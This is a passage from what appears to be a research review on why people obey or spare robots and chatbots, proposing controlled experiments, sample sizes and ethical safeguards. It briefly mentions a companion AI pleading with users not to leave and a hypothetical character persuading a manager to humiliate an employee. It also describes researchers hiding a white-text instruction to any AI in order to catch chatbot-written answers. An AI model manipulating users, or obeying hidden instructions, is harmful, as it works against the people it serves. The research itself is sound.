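People may obey an experimenter simply because they accept that person's right to run the experiment, even when it lacks prestige. If so, a robot would have authority wherever people accept that giving instructions is its job. Calling a robot the boss may not be enough to make them accept this. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* describes an experiment in which 32 people were more willing to take help from a robot when it assisted a human experimenter than when it was the experimenter itself. That experiment tested advice, and people could still follow orders from a robot they trust less as an adviser. No experiment has yet varied an agent's appearance, competence and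 official role together, so their relative importance has to be judged from scattered evidence.

### Predictions for lifelike characters

The table lists predictions of how five changes to an AI character or its setting would affect each kind of deference. The predictions are inferences, mostly from studies of robots and recorded voices. None of the obedience experiments described here used a current language model to give the orders.

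| Change | Obeying unwelcome orders | Agreeing with it aloud | Holding its opinion later, in private |
|---|---|---|---|
| More lifelike face and voice | Little change | Small increase if it seems able to disapprove | Little change |
| Reasons for its answers | Little change | Increase | Increase |
| Obvious mistakes | Small decrease | Decrease | Decrease |
| Official role, such as a supervisor at work | Increase | Increase | Little change |
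| Nobody can check what the user does | Decrease | Decrease | No change |

People will probably obey a lifelike character on a screen about as much as a person on the same screen, if both have the same role and the task is short. They will probably obey it less than a person in the room, especially when the work is long and dull. If realism itself confers authority, people should obey a lifelike supervisor clearly more than one that gives the same instructions in plain text.

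The same artificial agent would probably have different power over people in different roles. If an employer made it a supervisor, it could get people to do things they dislike, since refusing might have consequences at work. As a companion on someone's phone, it has no employer's authority behind it, and the user can close the app. In De Freitas's experiment, a plea not to leave kept people for less than a minute on average. A companion is more likely to influence its user through advice. After months of useful answers, people could come to trust it on moral questions too, even if it has shown competence only in other subjects.

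Harmful advice from a character poses a different danger from harmful orders. Someone who obeys an order they think is wrong feels a conflict and may refuse, slow down or complain, but someone the character has persuaded doesn't feel that conflict. If the character convinces a manager that an employee deserves humiliation, the manager may go further than the character suggested and continue after the conversation ends.

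Haring and colleagues propose reminding people that a robot has no feelings that a refusal could hurt. With a lifelike character, this reminder should reduce compliance that comes from politeness or pity. It should do little to reduce trust in the character's advice, because people can believe an adviser is right without thinking it has feelings.

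## Experiments that would test the predictions

Many experiments on artificial agents changed several things at once, so more than one explanation fits their results. Better experiments would change one or two features of an encounter and hold the rest fixed. They could do this without making participants believe a person was in danger.

### Seeing a victim and hearing an objection

The London volunteers who saw the Learner also heard her protest, so nobody knows which of the two affected them. To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to six groups. The Learner would communicate by text, by voice alone, or by voice with a visible body. In each medium, she would ask one group to let her stop, but not the other. She would respond to shocks with the same short "ow" in all six groups, and her protests would use the same words at the same points. In the groups without protests, she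 would instead make an equally long remark about the word list at those points, because any interruption can make people pause.

The researchers would record who stops early, how long people wait before each shock, and their skin conductance. A light could show when the time for an answer has run out, so that nobody delays a shock in the hope of a late reply. Participants would also have a button that hides the Learner's reactions while the shocks continue. Hiding the reactions would relieve personal distress but not empathic concern.

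| Result | Claim it would count against |
|---|---|
| A typed protest makes people wait and stop as much as the same protest from a visible Learner | The response depends on the place illusion |
| A typed protest has no effect, although the same people thank the Learner for her answers | A few social cues are enough to produce moral responses (CASA) |
| People stop giving shocks instead of hiding her reactions | People only want relief from their own distress |
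| Without a protest, people treat the visible Learner just as they treat the text one | Seeing a victim is enough |

The medium may also change what people believe. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) cites an experiment in which 25 people used ChatGPT by text and by voice. Voice made the chatbot seem more conscious and made people more polite to it. Researchers should therefore ask participants in every group how likely they think it is that the Learner can feel.

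The strength of the protest matters too, because a stronger protest might have an effect even if a mild one had none. One London volunteer told Slater and colleagues that he was not too upset because the Learner did not scream at him or insult him.

### How many participants the experiment needs

Early stopping is easy to interpret, but only large groups can show a difference in it. Suppose that 26 percent of people stop early for a visible Learner who protests, as in London, and that removing the protest halves this to 13 percent. The researchers want 80 percent power, which means an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall, at the usual 5 percent significance level. Each group then needs about

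(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.26 × 0.74 + 0.13 × 0.87) / (0.26 − 0.13)² ≈ 142 people.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The second bracket reflects how much the two percentages vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the difference between them. Using the more conservative Fisher exact test would require about 160 people per group. In London, 23 people saw the Learner. With that number in each group, the chance of detecting the fall would be about 20 percent.

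Six groups of 142 people, 852 in total, would probably still be too few to show that a protest has more effect when it comes from a visible Learner than when it comes as text. If 26 percent stopped for the visible protest and 13 percent stopped in each of the other three groups, this comparison would need about 247 people per group, because it combines the chance variation of four percentages instead of two.

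Six of 23 participants (26 percent) stopped early, which is compatible with a true rate from about 13 to 46 percent. If the true rate is 15 percent, as in the 2018 virtual study, detecting a drop to half that rate would take about 275 people per group. Waiting times and skin conductance need fewer participants because they give a graded measurement for everybody. About 64 people per group would be enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation. Waiting time would therefore make sense as the main outcome, with early stopping as a secondary one.

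### Changing what people believe about the agent

If people spare a chatbot because they think it might feel something, changing that belief should change how they treat it, but it should make little difference if they are restrained by an alief. To test this, researchers could have everyone use the same chatbot after reading different texts, all of them accurate. One group would read the reasons for thinking that such systems feel nothing, another would read why some scientists take the possibility of feeling seriously, and a control group would read about something else.

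Participants could then earn a bonus by sending the chatbot a cruel message. The bonus would start at five cents and rise until they accepted. The lowest amount they accepted would show how much they were willing to give up to avoid sending the message, and their skin conductance would show how strongly they reacted when they sent it. They would also estimate how likely it is that the chatbot can feel, half of them before the offer and half afterwards, in case the question itself makes people more careful.

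If the sceptical text convinced people that the chatbot feels nothing, but they still wanted just as much money, uncertainty would not explain their restraint. If their skin conductance fell along with their belief that it has feelings, that would count against alief. Both explanations could be partly right, with belief affecting the price and habit affecting the bodily reaction. If the texts failed to change people's estimates, the experiment would test neither explanation.

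Keeping a chatbot's behaviour the same across groups is difficult. Scientific American describes an experiment in which people talked to identical mental health chatbots. The researchers had told some people that the program had no motives, others that it had empathy, and the rest that it was manipulative. These expectations affected how people judged the chatbot and apparently also what it wrote, presumably because people who expected empathy wrote to it more warmly.

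Researchers can limit this problem by restricting what participants say. In *Perceived Agency During Agent-Avatar Control Transitions in Virtual Reality* (2026), participants could ask a virtual human only set questions, with no follow-ups. They later watched recordings of their conversations and moved a slider between "Real Human" and "Computer Program" to show who they had thought was in control at each moment. A similar slider from "feels nothing" to "feels something" could show whether a plea briefly raises doubts in people who otherwise deny that the chatbot has feelings.

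### Human and artificial authorities

Experiments on obedience to machines have rarely varied the purpose of the orders. In a better test, either a person or an animated character would tell participants to give shocks to a virtual Learner. Either one would appear on the same screen and use the same words, voice and timing. For half the participants, the Learner's answers would go into a real study of memory. For the other half, the researchers would delete the answers unread, and would tell participants so at the start. These variations make four groups. A fifth would follow written instructions, with nobody urging them to continue.

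In 2006, Slater and colleagues planned to use a virtual Experimenter. They noted that this would let them change the authority's personality or clothing, and create a sharper conflict with the Learner than a real Experimenter could.

The main outcome would be the number of shocks. During a pause halfway through, participants would rate how much they shared the study's aims. They would also divide responsibility between themselves, the authority and the Learner, which Milgram's participants did only after the experiment.

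Engaged followership predicts that people will obey more when the work has a purpose, whoever gives the orders. If people obeyed equally when the work was pointless, that would count against the theory, as long as the pointless version made them less committed. Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues ran a similar check on their writing exercise about science. The exercise almost certainly increased identification with science, and the two groups identified with other students to the same extent.

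If people obeyed the animated character while saying that they were responsible for the shocks, that would be evidence against the view that the agentic state is a loss of responsibility. If people given only written instructions continued for as long as everyone else, neither authority would be needed to explain why people continued.

This experiment would also need about 230 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap between human and artificial authorities as large as the one in the Polish file-renaming study.

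### Weeks of rude or polite use

Most experiments on spillover measure what people do a few minutes after talking to an AI. Two recent studies show that researchers can randomly assign people to different kinds of AI use for weeks. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, had 981 people use a chatbot for four weeks by text, neutral voice or engaging voice. The study had no group without AI, as Gu and colleagues point out. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) included such a group, assigning 1,400 American adults either to no AI or to 12 conversations over three weeks with one of three kinds of AI.

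A test of spillover could ask three groups of people to be rude, blunt or polite to a chatbot for several weeks, and have a fourth group do the same tasks without one. The blunt group matters because it resembles ordinary use. Shao and colleagues define bluntness as terse commands with no softening language or acknowledgement of the AI's answers. The fourth group needs tasks because any regular activity might affect people. In the study with 1,400 people, those without AI had nothing to do between the first and last surveys.

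The experiments should measure how participants treat real people in situations unlike their conversations with the chatbot. Participants could divide money with a stranger, or deal with a human assistant who has made a mistake and doesn't know which group the participant is in. Researchers could also ask friends to rate participants' manners before and after, and measure cooperation. Gu and colleagues describe a study by Harrell and Traeger in which 4,171 people played economic games, and those who had met uncooperative bots then cooperated less with humans.

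If an experiment asks for written answers, the researchers need to make sure that participants don't use a chatbot to write them. Bernays and colleagues hid an instruction in white text for any AI to use the word "oblivious", and caught 19 replies this way.

If practice causes spillover, the rude group should treat people worst, and the difference should grow with the number of conversations. If rudeness to a chatbot brings relief, the rude group should treat people better than the other groups. If personality explains why the same users abuse both chatbots and people, the groups should not differ, but people who were rude at the start would still be ruder at the end. Measuring everyone again a month later would show whether any change lasts.

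In Tey's experiments, an AI partner had a small effect on how harshly people judged someone else's work (d = 0.24). Detecting an effect of that size would take about 273 people per group. A study with four groups would need to recruit roughly 1,365 people if a fifth of them drop out. Kind people may be especially likely to leave the rude group, which would make those who remain look worse. The researchers should therefore try to measure everyone at the end, including people who gave up on the chatbot or ignored the instructions.

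Researchers could instead study rudeness that people choose for themselves by varying how the assistant responds to it. *No Universal Courtesy* cites a study in which gentle corrections from a voice assistant made users more polite, though people who felt judged resisted. This design leaves the choice to the user, but being corrected could directly affect how people treat others.

### Guessing the purpose and other problems

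Participants look for clues to what an experiment is about, which psychologists call demand characteristics, and may then behave as they think the researchers want. *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article* compares neglecting these clues to using contaminated Petri dishes. According to *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments* (2024), researchers often fail to control for them in studies involving computers, particularly when they measure something objective, such as performance. Waiting time is also objective, but someone who guesses that the study is about compassion can easily wait longer.

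Experiments sometimes give participants cues about what to do. In their review, Pucci and Gagliardi discuss a virtual footbridge study in which a recorded voice told participants that they could push the man onto the track. They add that only a handful of virtual-reality studies of moral dilemmas measured people's tendency to give socially approved answers.

Participants who guess the hypothesis may distort results less than researchers fear. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a test with more than 12,000 participants in which revealing the hypothesis did not change the results. However, that test used survey experiments, and a volunteer sitting beside a researcher may have a stronger wish to please. The paper's own safeguards include describing the study truthfully but broadly and asking participants at the end what they thought its purpose was, so that researchers can exclude anyone who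 guessed. In an experiment on protests, people who hear the Learner object are more likely to guess the purpose. Excluding them would leave groups that are no longer comparable, so the main analysis should include everyone.

People may also put up with discomfort and continue because they feel bound by their agreement to take part, as Slater and colleagues suggest their volunteers may have done. Researchers could test this by paying people in full at the start and providing a stop button, so that leaving doesn't require a conversation. Another group could do an equally long but harmless task, to show how many people leave for other reasons.

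Participants' knowledge of Milgram's experiments is harder to deal with. Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues did not advertise their study to psychology students or postgraduates, but many other people have heard of Milgram. Asking participants about him just before the session would remind them of his experiments, and if they were asked afterwards, the Learner's protests might affect their answers. Researchers could avoid both problems by asking several weeks earlier, in a questionnaire that also covers many other topics. Researchers could also change the story, for example by asking participants to keep waking an exhausted character instead of giving shocks.

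The novelty of virtual reality can also influence people. *All Factors Should Matter!* (2021) describes an experiment with 51 people in which a researcher encouraged participants to change their answers to problems. Those in virtual reality gave in more easily than those in an ordinary room, but the experiment did not account for how familiar they were with virtual reality. In a new experiment, participants could first get used to the technology in unrelated virtual scenes. These should not contain suffering characters, because practice with them might weaken the response the experiment is meant to measure. One encounter per person is safer, because repetition makes a scene feel like a game. Pucci and Gagliardi report this criticism of a study that took people through eight dilemmas in rapid succession.

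### Characters driven by language models

A Learner driven by a language model, unlike a scripted one, can answer a participant who says, "I'm sorry, they're making me do this." This should make the scene more plausible. It would also let researchers study apologies, bargaining and arguments with an authority, which are hard to script.

The disadvantage is that every participant meets a slightly different character. If the Learner pleads harder with people who speak kindly to her, kind people may stop early because of the pleading rather than their kindness. Random assignment does not solve this problem, because a description that makes participants kinder could also make the character more appealing, and the researchers could not tell which change affected the outcome.

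As a compromise, researchers could fix the wording and timing of the protests and orders, and let the model improvise only between them. Raters who do not know which group each participant was in could score how strongly the character objected in each conversation. Other participants could watch recordings of the sessions, which would show how much the character's words affect people who cannot influence what it says.

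Results from one model may not apply to another, because current models respond to abuse very differently. *No Universal Courtesy* notes that the 2024 politeness experiment with 1,684 people used a single unnamed model, so its findings may not hold for current systems. Researchers should report the exact model version, keep it unchanged throughout the study and preferably test more than one model.

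### Is distress acceptable without deception?

Milgram deceived and distressed his participants. Virtual experiments can avoid the deception but not all of the distress, because distress is part of what they measure. Slater and colleagues told their volunteers the truth, reminded them that they could leave, and checked them for ill effects. At the end, the virtual Learner reappeared and told them that "Nothing happened, I'm fine."

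Many of the London volunteers were surprised by their own reactions, so they had not fully known what they were agreeing to. This weakens the argument that adults may agree to an upsetting simulation just as they may choose to watch a horror film. Researchers can now warn people that earlier participants found such experiments more upsetting than they had expected. Every group should receive the warning, because it might itself make people expect to be upset.

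Pucci and Gagliardi describe a stricter standard, the Equivalence Principle, which holds that if it would be wrong to put someone through an experience in reality, it is also wrong to do so in a simulation that they experience as if it were real. They quote critics who call the London experiment "capable of traumatizing its subject despite its virtual nature". The principle is convincing when the experience itself does the damage, as a panic attack does, but less so when the real event would be wrong because it hurts somebody else or depends on a lie. Milgram's participants learned what they were willing to do to a man they thought was in pain, whereas the London volunteers learned how they treated an animation.

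The objection becomes stronger as simulations become more realistic. *Real moral problems in the use of virtual reality* (2018) argues that some virtual experiences can be unethical when they combine "perspectival fidelity" (the simulation closely reproduces a person's own point of view) with "context realism" (the situation seems believable). Researchers want both because they make people more likely to behave as they would in real life, so the improvements that make an experiment more informative can also make it harder to justify.

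Slater and colleagues recognised that Milgram's ethical problem would return if people could no longer readily distinguish virtual reality from reality. A lifelike character that answers freely could make that distinction harder, because participants might suspect that a hidden person is speaking. Researchers could pause the session to ask whether participants are certain that nobody is being hurt, and end it if they are not. They could also use the least realistic character that would still let them answer their research question. Recorded characters have another advantage over language models, because nobody has reason to think that a recording can suffer.

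Asking participants to be rude to a chatbot for weeks could make them ruder to their colleagues and families, who never agreed to take part. Researchers could more safely recruit people who are already blunt with chatbots and ask a random half to be polite. If that half then treated other people better than the rest did, it would be evidence that tone with chatbots carries over to people. It would not show whether cruelty to a chatbot makes people crueller, and researchers may be unable to test that directly without risking the harm they want to measure.
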